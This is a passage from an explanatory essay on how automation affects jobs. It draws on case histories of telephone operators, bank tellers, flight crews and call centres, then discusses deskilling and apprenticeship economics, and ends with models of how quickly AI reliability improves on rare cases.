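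Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were less likely to have a job, and those who did were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other work in the telephone industry, while others, especially older women, had left the workforce.

Younger women did better. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. Offices hired more typists and secretaries, and restaurants hired more staff. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that hadn't previously employed secretaries. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

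Telephone operators' jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment, so their loss was easier to absorb than the loss of many occupations at once would be. Young women found work because other industries were hiring them, and the new jobs had little to do with the hard calls.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over the most common part of a bank teller's work, handing out cash, yet the number of American tellers grew for decades after banks introduced the machines. According to James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

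Bessen also argued that handling cash came to matter less in tellers' work and knowing customers came to matter more, because a teller who knew them could sell them loans and other profitable services. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015) presented the case as a correction to the common belief that such machines destroy jobs.

Bessen's two figures, 35 percent fewer tellers in each branch and 43 percent more branches, imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 percent. Any growth in teller jobs must have come from other places or other years. Deregulation also gave banks a reason to open branches. Many states had restricted where banks could open them, but state governments began relaxing these rules in the 1970s, and Congress did so in 1994. The evidence therefore supports the claim that new branches made up for most of the lost work, but not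 that cash machines created jobs.

#### After the peak

The official counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and from the same survey in May 2007, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023.

| Date | US bank tellers | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | $9.97 |
| May 2007 | 607,960 | $11.36 |
| May 2011 | 544,150 | $12.27 |
| May 2020 | 423,570 | $15.85 |
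| May 2023 | 340,820 | $18.68 |

Between 2007 and 2023, the number of bank tellers fell by 44 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts teller employment at 339,200 in 2025. That figure doesn't show that the decline has stopped, because it comes from the bureau's projections programme, which uses a slightly different method.

The writer David Oks argued in a 2026 essay that the familiar story about cash machines and tellers ends too early. Cash machines took over part of the work inside a branch, but smartphones let customers bank without going to one. Tellers' remaining work was worth paying for only while customers came to the branch, however good tellers were at it. Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, report that the number of American branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 and that banks then closed branches at an unprecedented rate.

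Smartphones explain the long decline in bank teller jobs better than they explain how it began. There were 10 percent fewer tellers in 2011 than in 2007, the year Apple started selling the iPhone. The financial crisis happened between those years, and bank mergers also led to branch closures.

The decline in bank tellers was hard to predict, even for forecasters who knew about the technology. In its outlook for 2010 to 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected online and mobile banking to reduce branch visits but still projected 1 percent more tellers. The number of tellers fell by 22 percent between 2011 and 2020.

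#### The tellers who remain

The Bureau now expects the number of tellers to fall by another 13 percent, to 294,500, by 2035. One reason is that it expects more capable cash machines to leave tellers with "only the most complex customer service tasks", so that banks will need fewer of them. This is the opposite of what the hard-case argument predicts. The Bureau also expects banks to use video kiosks, through which a teller in one place can serve customers at several branches. This is the same kind of pooling that lets a small group of remote agents help a large fleet of robotaxis.

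Complex work hasn't raised tellers' pay much relative to that of other workers. Their average hourly pay rose by 64 percent between 2007 and 2023, compared with about 61 percent for all American workers. Banks still usually require no more than a high school diploma and train new tellers on the job.

Teller employment fell more gradually than telephone operator employment. The average fall of about 3.5 percent a year is smaller than the share of tellers who leave anyway, so banks can often shrink their staff by not replacing everyone who leaves. Although the occupation is declining, the Bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year until 2035, all to replace departing workers.

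### Flight engineers and pilots

Aircraft cockpits have lost workers one occupation at a time. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment removed the need for the navigator and radio operator. The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure from a panel behind the pilots.

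From 1948, American rules required a flight engineer on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced this limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload. Manufacturers could then design jets, such as the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737, for a crew of two. Pilots' unions objected, and for more than a decade United Airlines flew the 737 with a third pilot.

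The dispute peaked over two larger aircraft, the Boeing 757 and 767. After the Air Line Pilots Association threatened a nationwide stoppage, President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size in March 1981. It reported in July that the new aircraft did not need a third crew member to fly safely. Boeing had already built some 767s with a flight engineer's station, and converted them to two-pilot cockpits. In 1989 the Boeing 747-400 brought the two-person cockpit to the largest airliners.

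Computers had taken over most of the flight engineer's routine work. They monitored the aircraft's systems, displayed any faults on a screen and showed the pilots what to do. Engineers lost their jobs gradually because airlines fly aircraft for decades, and some engineers were still working on old cargo jets in this century. At many American airlines the flight engineer was a qualified pilot waiting for promotion to co-pilot, so losing the engineer's seat didn't necessarily end a career. Specialists who had never trained as pilots had fewer options.

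#### Why emergencies did not save the engineer

Flight engineers were valuable in emergencies, when several systems could fail together. But designers could reduce such emergencies by making the systems simpler and more reliable. The pilots, who were already on board, could handle the remaining ones at almost no extra cost to the airline.

Smaller cockpit crews somewhat reduced safety margins. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 exploded shortly after the aircraft left Singapore, damaging many other systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through dozens of fault messages before they could prepare to land. They had five experienced pilots in the cockpit only because two were there to assess the captain and each other. A normal crew would have had less help. Airlines and regulators accepted this risk because such events are so rare.

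#### Why the second pilot is harder to remove

A second pilot protects the flight if the first one fails. Better engines or hydraulics don't stop a pilot from having a heart attack, falling asleep or misreading an instrument. If only one pilot is on board, nobody else there can take over, and a remote pilot would depend on a radio link that could fail when it was needed. The aircraft also can't stop and wait for help, as a robotaxi usually can. Airlines operate more than 35 million flights a year, so an event that disables one pilot on one flight in a million would happen about 35 times a year.

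Manufacturers have tried to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry three or four so that some can rest. In 2021, Reuters reported that Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific were working on a system that would let one pilot fly alone at cruising altitude while a second slept, so that a long flight could operate with two pilots.

In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study it had commissioned on letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, they couldn't sufficiently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A pilot alone might fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing, and a colleague who has just woken up may be too groggy to take over quickly. A lone pilot also has no one to catch mistakes, and can't leave the cockpit to use the toilet. Flying the entire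 journey with one pilot would be even harder to justify.

Piloting is the clearest case in which rare emergencies preserve a job, because nobody can predict which flight will have one. Whether pilots stay skilled enough to handle emergencies is a separate problem.

Airlines also have less to gain per customer from removing a pilot than taxi companies have from removing a driver, and more to lose if something goes wrong. If a second pilot costs an airline $250 an hour and the aircraft carries 160 passengers, each passenger pays about $1.56 an hour for that protection. A taxi passenger travelling alone pays for all of the driver's time, perhaps $20 an hour.

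Passengers' attitudes also favour keeping pilots. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year, or less than $10 per passenger. In its survey of 8,000 people, only 17 percent said they would be likely to take a pilotless flight. Those answers could change, since many people were once uneasy about lifts without an attendant, but airlines have little reason to be the first to try pilotless flights.

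### Call centres

Call centres come closer than the other cases to having machines do the routine work and people do the rest, because software now handles some customers' calls and messages from start to finish. Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment in the industry was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It compared employment at the end of each quarter since 2009 with the level a year earlier. Employment fell only in the latest eight of the 70 quarters, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

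The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow at about the same pace as other office work, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation, but there could be other causes, such as customers using apps instead of telephoning. The comparison also relies on data from Revelio, which come largely from online professional profiles and cover some countries and workers better than others.

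A fall of 5.3 percent is small beside Karpathy's prediction that AI would take about 80 percent of call-centre volume. If that had already happened, the total number of calls had stayed the same, and each remaining call took twice as long as the old average, the industry would need only 40 percent of its old hours. Enormous growth in the number of calls could explain the difference, but it is much more likely that software has taken far less than 80 percent of them. Call-centre employment therefore isn't yet good evidence of how many people hard cases alone would employ.

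Companies expect larger savings. Revelio reports that TP, one of the largest call-centre operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. Both companies have reason to impress investors, so these figures are better evidence of what managers intend than of what the software can do.

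#### Growth in the Philippines

Contact centres in the Philippines have kept hiring. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million workers, about 60,000 (nearly 4 percent) more than a year earlier.

Industry growth doesn't rule out job losses from AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and might have hired even more people without automation. The industry once aimed to have 2.5 million workers across all outsourced office and technology services by 2028, but its best-case target is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the lower target partly corrects an unrealistic one, and doesn't take it as proof that AI has reduced employment.

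AI may help move jobs to the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune in May 2026 that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when software lowers language barriers. If so, some of the new jobs in Manila may have moved there from richer countries.

AI also makes the remaining workers more productive. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced agents gained the most. If the number of problems stayed the same, a firm could resolve them in 13 percent fewer hours. Cheaper support could attract enough new clients to keep total hours from falling, but Punongbayan warns that demand might grow only slightly.

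#### Where the workers went

Few former call-centre workers have moved into better jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software, data or helping business clients use a product, and their median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

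This resembles what happened to telephone operators, who had a harder time finding other work than their younger successors did. Revelio's figures cover only people who moved to another job, so they don't show how many stopped working. They also don't show whether the people who moved had lost their old jobs or chosen to leave.

New workers may be affected first. Punongbayan also cites an August 2026 Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of young people in other occupations, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The study describes this as an early sign, not proof that AI was the cause.

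#### Firms that cut too far

Some companies have dismissed call-centre staff and then wanted people back, as Karpathy predicted. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered service quality, and that Klarna would hire staff so that customers could always speak to a person.

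Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In August 2025 it withdrew a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank's union had said that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones.

These reversals show that firms can overestimate AI, but not that the jobs are safe. Klarna planned to hire flexible remote workers rather than rebuild its old workforce, and later in 2025 it said its assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents. Commonwealth Bank also ended an arrangement with offshore contractors after introducing AI, which eliminated hundreds of jobs, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). The bank didn't have to announce redundancies because the workers weren't its employees.

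*Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, an online forum post, attributes the dismissals and rehiring to technology that isn't good enough yet. The author puts the cost of a human agent at $2 to $10 a call, compared with pennies for AI, and thinks the number of calls to answer is fairly fixed. If both claims are right, firms that rehired people will keep trying to replace them, and lower costs won't produce enough new calls to keep everyone busy.

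### How far such cases can be trusted

These four occupations are not a representative sample. People cite bank tellers because their story is surprising, and telephone operators because the job loss was so complete. Jobs that changed a little, or shrank slowly for several reasons, rarely become examples. A writer can make automation look harmless by citing the tellers of 2007, or harmful by citing the operators.

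Bessen tried to avoid this problem in a 2016 paper by checking what had happened by 2010 to each of the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census. Most still existed. About 30, such as boarding-house keeper, had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, and five, such as telegraph operator, because the technology they used had become obsolete. He attributed only one disappearance, that of lift operators, mainly to automation.

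This is good evidence that machines seldom take over every task in an occupation, but much weaker evidence about the number of jobs, because Bessen counted occupations and not the people in them. Most telephone operator jobs disappeared, but the occupation stayed on his list because a few operators were still working, and an occupation can last like this for decades.

Some job losses don't appear in a list of occupations. The American government's current classification puts airline pilots, co-pilots and flight engineers in a single occupation, which will stay on the list as long as there are pilots, even when flight engineers are gone. The same could happen in an insurance office if the people who process routine claims and those who investigate odd ones are all called claims handlers.

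Employment in a partly automated job can stay high for decades before it falls, so the date of the count matters as well. The number of telephone operators was growing quickly in 1910, two decades after Strowger's invention. The United States had more than 600,000 tellers in 2007, nearly four decades after its banks began installing cash machines. People were still needed in both cases because the service around the machine hadn't changed yet, and employment fell when the service changed.

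Call centres could be at a similar point, but could change faster. AT&T had to replace telephones, directories and buildings city by city, while a company that already uses software to answer calls can improve that software everywhere at once. But Feigenbaum and Gross note that dial service eliminated local operators more abruptly than technology is likely to eliminate most jobs today, because a whole town often switched on a single day.

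Hiring usually gives an earlier warning of job losses than total employment, because firms can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. Hours of work per customer are even more informative. The number of tellers in each urban branch fell by a third while total teller employment held up, so the remaining jobs depended on banks continuing to open branches. In a call centre, the equivalent figure is staff hours per thousand customers. If it is falling quickly, steady employment depends on finding more customers every year.

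## Whether people stay good at hard cases

A claims handler who can spot a suspicious fire claim has usually settled hundreds of ordinary claims first. Once software settles the ordinary claims, the insurer has reason to keep the handler only while the handler does better than the software on the hard ones. But the handler no longer gets the practice that built this advantage, and new handlers may never develop it.

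### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at the tasks it leaves them. She was writing about automated factories and aircraft cockpits, where engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the engineers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought automation weakened both abilities.

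An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. The operator may also not know what the plant has been doing. Before automation, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but nobody has time for that in an emergency. Something has usually gone wrong when the operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

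Monitoring an automated system is hard too, since experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't closely watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge also feared that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned running plants by hand, which later operators would never acquire.

Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies and applies best to people who wait for a machine to fail. Bainbridge noted that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice. A specialist who handles hard claims all day does too, and pooling claims from many offices adds to that practice. A kind of claim that one office sees every three years comes up about 33 times a year in a group that serves a hundred such offices. The people most likely to lose their skill are those who stand by or check the software's work.

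### Missing what is rare

Another problem for checkers is that people often miss things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport baggage scans, for a target object. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, where about 1 percent of scans then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in one session and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed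 in ordinary work.

The six radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so the two readings differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues couldn't avoid this, since radiologists would notice if half their real patients suddenly had cancer. They argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have worked against the study's result.

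Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They repeated the experiment with 20 people but let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2 percent of pictures contained a target, corrections cut the share of targets this group missed from 27 to 10 percent. Many of them had noticed the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such errors mattered much in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The later mammogram experiment suggests that radiologists miss rare targets for other reasons.

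*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but stayed about as good at telling targets from other objects. This shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could get data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Experimenters also often tell people after each picture whether they were right, which enlarges the shift and seldom happens at work.

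People miss more hard cases when there are many kinds, since each kind is rarer than hard cases as a whole. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

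Sorting the cases changes how often the people checking them see a hard one. In the earlier example, a useful confidence score sent handlers 140 claims, of which 45 were hard, so handlers are likely to be alert to hard claims. The other 860 claims include only five hard ones, so a person checking them would be looking for one claim in 172. The better the software sorts, the less the insurer gains by paying a person to check the claims it doesn't send to handlers.

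### Doctors after working with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that started using AI to spot these growths in late 2021. A trial switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

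The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

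But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier. With AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below their unaided rate before they had AI. Either their skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

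Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to do the work, because only three months had passed and they were still doing 47 percent of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Regular practice might not fix that.

People may take longer to forget skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they could no longer do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

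### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots resemble Bainbridge's operators because the autopilot does most of the flying. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover from it, and all 228 people on board died. Other crews had the same fault and landed safely, so the accident doesn't show how well most pilots would cope.

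Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

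This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade, but it isn't reassuring for office workers, whose hard cases are almost entirely mental. The sample was small, and Casner's team had no record of how well the same pilots had flown years earlier. Airline pilots also normally learn by hand-flying small aircraft, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who never had that practice.

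### Who trains the next experts

Routine cases give junior workers practice and pay for their training. Firms hesitate to train workers whom rivals could then hire away, a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains how law firms deal with this. They can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which covers the cost of training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate loses the practice and the billable work that paid for the training.

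#### A model of the bargain

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when firms will still train juniors in exchange for their work. In their model, the junior has no savings and can't make a binding promise to repay the firm later, so the firm keeps what the junior produces during training. The firm also teaches slowly, because a junior who learned everything at once could then leave.

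A simplified version shows how this works. Let $H$ be the yearly output of a fully trained worker, $T$ the length of training in years, and $r$ the rate at which both sides discount future income. At time $t$ the junior can produce $X_t$ a year, at this firm or elsewhere. The firm teaches as fast as it can without making it worthwhile to leave, which means that

$$X_t = H e^{-r(T-t)}$$

The value of the junior's output to the firm, at the start of training, is then

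$$V = \int_0^T e^{-rt} X_t \, dt = H\,T e^{-rT}$$

This is largest when $T = 1/r$. The junior then starts with output of $H/e$, about 37 percent of a trained worker's, where $e \approx 2.718$ is Euler's number.

Now suppose AI alone can produce $A$ a year at almost no cost. A junior who produces less than $A$ is no use to the firm, so training has to start at $A$ or above. If $H/A$ is greater than $e$, the firm was going to start above $A$ anyway and nothing changes. If it is smaller, training shrinks to $\ln(H/A)/r$ years and its value to the firm becomes $A \ln(H/A)/r$. With $r$ at 20 percent, the results are:

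| Yearly output of AI alone | Yearly output of a trained worker | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 5.0 years | $368,000 |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 5.0 years | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| $150,000 | $200,000 | 1.4 years | $216,000 |
| $180,000 | $200,000 | 0.5 years | $95,000 |
| $150,000 | $400,000 | 4.9 years | $736,000 |

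If recruiting and supervising each junior costs $250,000, the firm stops training in the fourth and fifth rows. In the last row, AI has also doubled what a trained worker can produce, and training is worth more than ever. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo said the two effects are in a race. Whether people stay good at hard cases depends on whether AI makes experts much more productive or only comes close to matching them.

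The model assumes that juniors can take everything they learn to another employer. When much of that knowledge is specific to one firm, the firm risks less by teaching it.

#### When firms train too few people

Other economists argue that firms will automate too much junior work even where training would benefit society. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) argues that this happens because juniors without savings can't pay experts enough to teach them. Ide estimates that automating 5 percent of entry-level work would lower American growth per person by 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30 percent would lower it by 0.35 points. In the second case, the lost growth would cancel a one-time productivity gain of 7 percent within 20 years. Ide calls these calculations rough, and they leave out any help that AI gives to innovation.

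Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, point to a different cause. When a firm gives juniors work they can learn from, their future employers benefit too, but the firm ignores that benefit when it decides what to automate. The paper's model can settle into either of two states. In one, experienced managers use cheap AI to create new tasks, which give juniors more to learn from. In the other, which the economists call a human-capital trap, AI does all the entry-level work and nobody learns on the job.

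#### What has happened to entry-level hiring

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had lagged 13 percent behind that of their peers in less exposed work since 2022, according to AEI's *Learning by doing* (2025). Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites a study of firms that adopted AI. Junior employment at those firms fell mainly because they hired more slowly, and they promoted more of their existing juniors.

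Economists disagree about the cause. Two other possible explanations are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic. These are less likely because the Stanford researchers still found the gap after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. However, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2025 and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Those workers already had jobs, so this is a weaker test of whether firms hire fewer beginners. Radiology is a counterexample, since the number of American training posts has reached a record, though public money pays for much of that training.

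AI might also teach juniors some of what routine work used to. In the customer support study mentioned earlier, the least experienced agents gained the most from an AI assistant, and agents who had used it kept some of the improvement when it broke down. But in a trial at Anthropic, described by Scientific American, 52 software engineers learned a basic coding task, half of them with AI help, and the AI group then averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the task, compared with 67 percent for the others. The quiz tested what the engineers remembered from one short exercise, while the support agents had used their assistant for months. The agents also only had to give better answers, whereas the engineers did worst on questions about finding errors, the skill a checker needs.

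### Keeping the skill alive

The simplest remedy is to give people some routine cases. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short time each shift. If the claims office gave handlers one routine claim in 20, at the old average of about 25 minutes each, that would add 20 hours a week to the 100 they spend on hard claims. The office could manage that, but the Polish doctors did far more unaided work than that and their detection rate still fell.

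Another way to keep people good at spotting rare cases is to plant known ones among the real cases. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of the letter L for an occasional T. When the researchers added one planted T for every five ordinary screens and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Many countries already require airports to project images of weapons into baggage scans. An insurer could plant fake claims, but it can't plant a kind of fraud that nobody has thought of.

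Simulators have the same limit. Bainbridge advised trainers to use them to teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Casner and colleagues found in 2013 that airline pilots responded well to emergencies such as a stall when these were presented as they had been in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. Operators who rarely have to step in also get little experience from their ordinary work, so Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

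To preserve apprenticeships, Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for a time after training, or that governments could offer grants and loans. Universities could also train students beyond what AI can do before firms hire them. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize firms to create new ones. They warn against a general tax on AI because it would also discourage the new tasks. These proposals rest on models, and none has had a real test. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution" to the loss of skills.

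### Scarcer experts and weaker ones

If firms train fewer juniors, people who learned before automation become scarcer and can charge more, as in Autor and Thompson's model of expertise. Their successors may also be scarce and well paid, but worse at the work.

Suppose a wrong decision on a hard claim costs the insurer $2,000 on average. An experienced handler gets 10 percent wrong and takes two hours at $40 an hour, so each claim costs $80 in wages and $200 in mistakes, or $280 in total. Software that costs almost nothing to run would be cheaper only if it got fewer than 14 percent wrong. Now suppose the insurer cuts training, and the next generation of handlers gets 20 percent wrong and, being scarce, earns $60 an hour. Each claim then costs $520, and the insurer would save money with software that got a quarter of the hard claims wrong. The handlers would be easier to replace even though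 the software had not improved.

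## How fast machines learn the rare cases

The insurer in the last example could replace its handlers once software got fewer than a quarter of the hard claims wrong. That comparison depends on how much the software improves as well as on the handlers' skill. Whether unusual claims give people a lasting advantage depends on how much effort, data and computing power each further gain in reliability requires, and on how fast firms add them.

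### The march of nines

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, and the "march of nines" sums up what he learned there. He told Patel that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his team got through two or three nines in those years. If one nine takes an amount of work $e$, a team that has done an amount $E$ has a machine that still fails on a share of cases

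$$h = 10^{-E/e}$$

This share never reaches zero, so complete automation stays out of reach. But human work per case falls tenfold at every step. In the claims office, with 1,000 claims a week and two hours for each one the software can't settle, the numbers are:

| Claims the software settles | Hard claims a week | Hours of human work a week | Growth in claims that would restore 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
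| 90% | 100 | 200 | none |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 10-fold |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 | 100-fold |
| 99.99% | 1 every ten weeks | 0.2 | 1,000-fold |

The step from 90 to 99 percent removes 180 of the 200 hours, and the later steps together can remove only 20 more. So full automation can be decades away even though most of the jobs disappear early. If machines gain two or three nines in five years, the hours per claim fall by 60 to 75 percent a year, and the number of claims would have to grow 2.5- to 4-fold every year to keep total hours from falling.

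Jobs that require someone to be present throughout, like those of the safety operators in early driverless taxis, can last through several tenfold reductions in the failure rate and then disappear all at once.

How many nines of reliability a firm needs also depends on how much work the machine does. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. An equally careful coding agent would make mistakes far more often than every seven years, because it produces seven years of human output in much less time. If a firm's volume grows tenfold, it needs one more nine to keep the number of failures the same.

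Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, later nines arrive faster when effort grows. Suppose a nine takes two years at today's level of effort. Four nines take eight years at constant effort, but if effort doubles every year, they arrive after about 1.3, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.7 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects that Karpathy's forecasts assume a steady pace, although investment has been growing quickly and AI already helps to develop better AI.

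Driving may also be a poor guide to office work. Patel suggested that self-driving engineers spent much of their time building basic perception and common sense, which language models already have, so moving AI into a new occupation might be like moving a robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models generalise that well, but agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. That suggests AI will become highly reliable in a claims office sooner than it did in taxis.

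### A model of the tail

Karpathy's rule describes one team's experience and doesn't explain why each nine should take the same amount of work. A simple model of the long tail suggests a reason. If we rank the kinds of claim from most common to rarest, we can assume that the kind at rank $r$ makes up a share of all claims proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. When $\alpha$ is 2, the second most common kind is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common.

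Suppose also that software masters a kind of claim once it has seen enough examples of it. After $N$ claims, it has mastered every kind down to a rank proportional to $N^{1/\alpha}$. The claims of all the rarer kinds together then make up a share

$$h \propto N^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

With an exponent of 2, the share of hard claims is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times more data cuts that share to a tenth of its earlier level. Other exponents give very different results.

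| Exponent | Hard claims left after 100 times more data | Extra data for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 10% | 100 times |
| 3 | 5% | 32 times |

As the exponent gets closer to 1, more of the work lies in kinds of claim that hardly ever recur, and people keep that work longer.

How long this takes depends on who collects the data. A single office with a steady stream of claims would need a century to collect a hundred times its first year's data. A software supplier that serves a hundred such offices has that much after one year. If one office sees a stolen car with two registered owners every three years, a supplier with 3,000 offices sees a thousand a year. So a claim that each handler rarely sees can be common in the supplier's data. If the supplier's data double every year, an exponent of 2 means that the share of hard claims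 falls by 29 percent a year, or tenfold (one nine) every six or seven years.

The model seems to contradict Karpathy, since each nine takes a hundred times as much data as the one before. But engineers also look for situations in which the machine fails, then collect or simulate examples of them. Even so, with an exponent of 2, each nine involves ten times as many kinds of situation as the last. The work per nine could stay constant if the kinds became rare much faster. For example, if each kind were 10 percent less common than the one before, handling 22 more kinds would add another nine. The work could also stay constant if one change dealt with many kinds at once, as Waymo's update for dark junctions did, or if the firm redesigned the service so that some kinds stopped arising.

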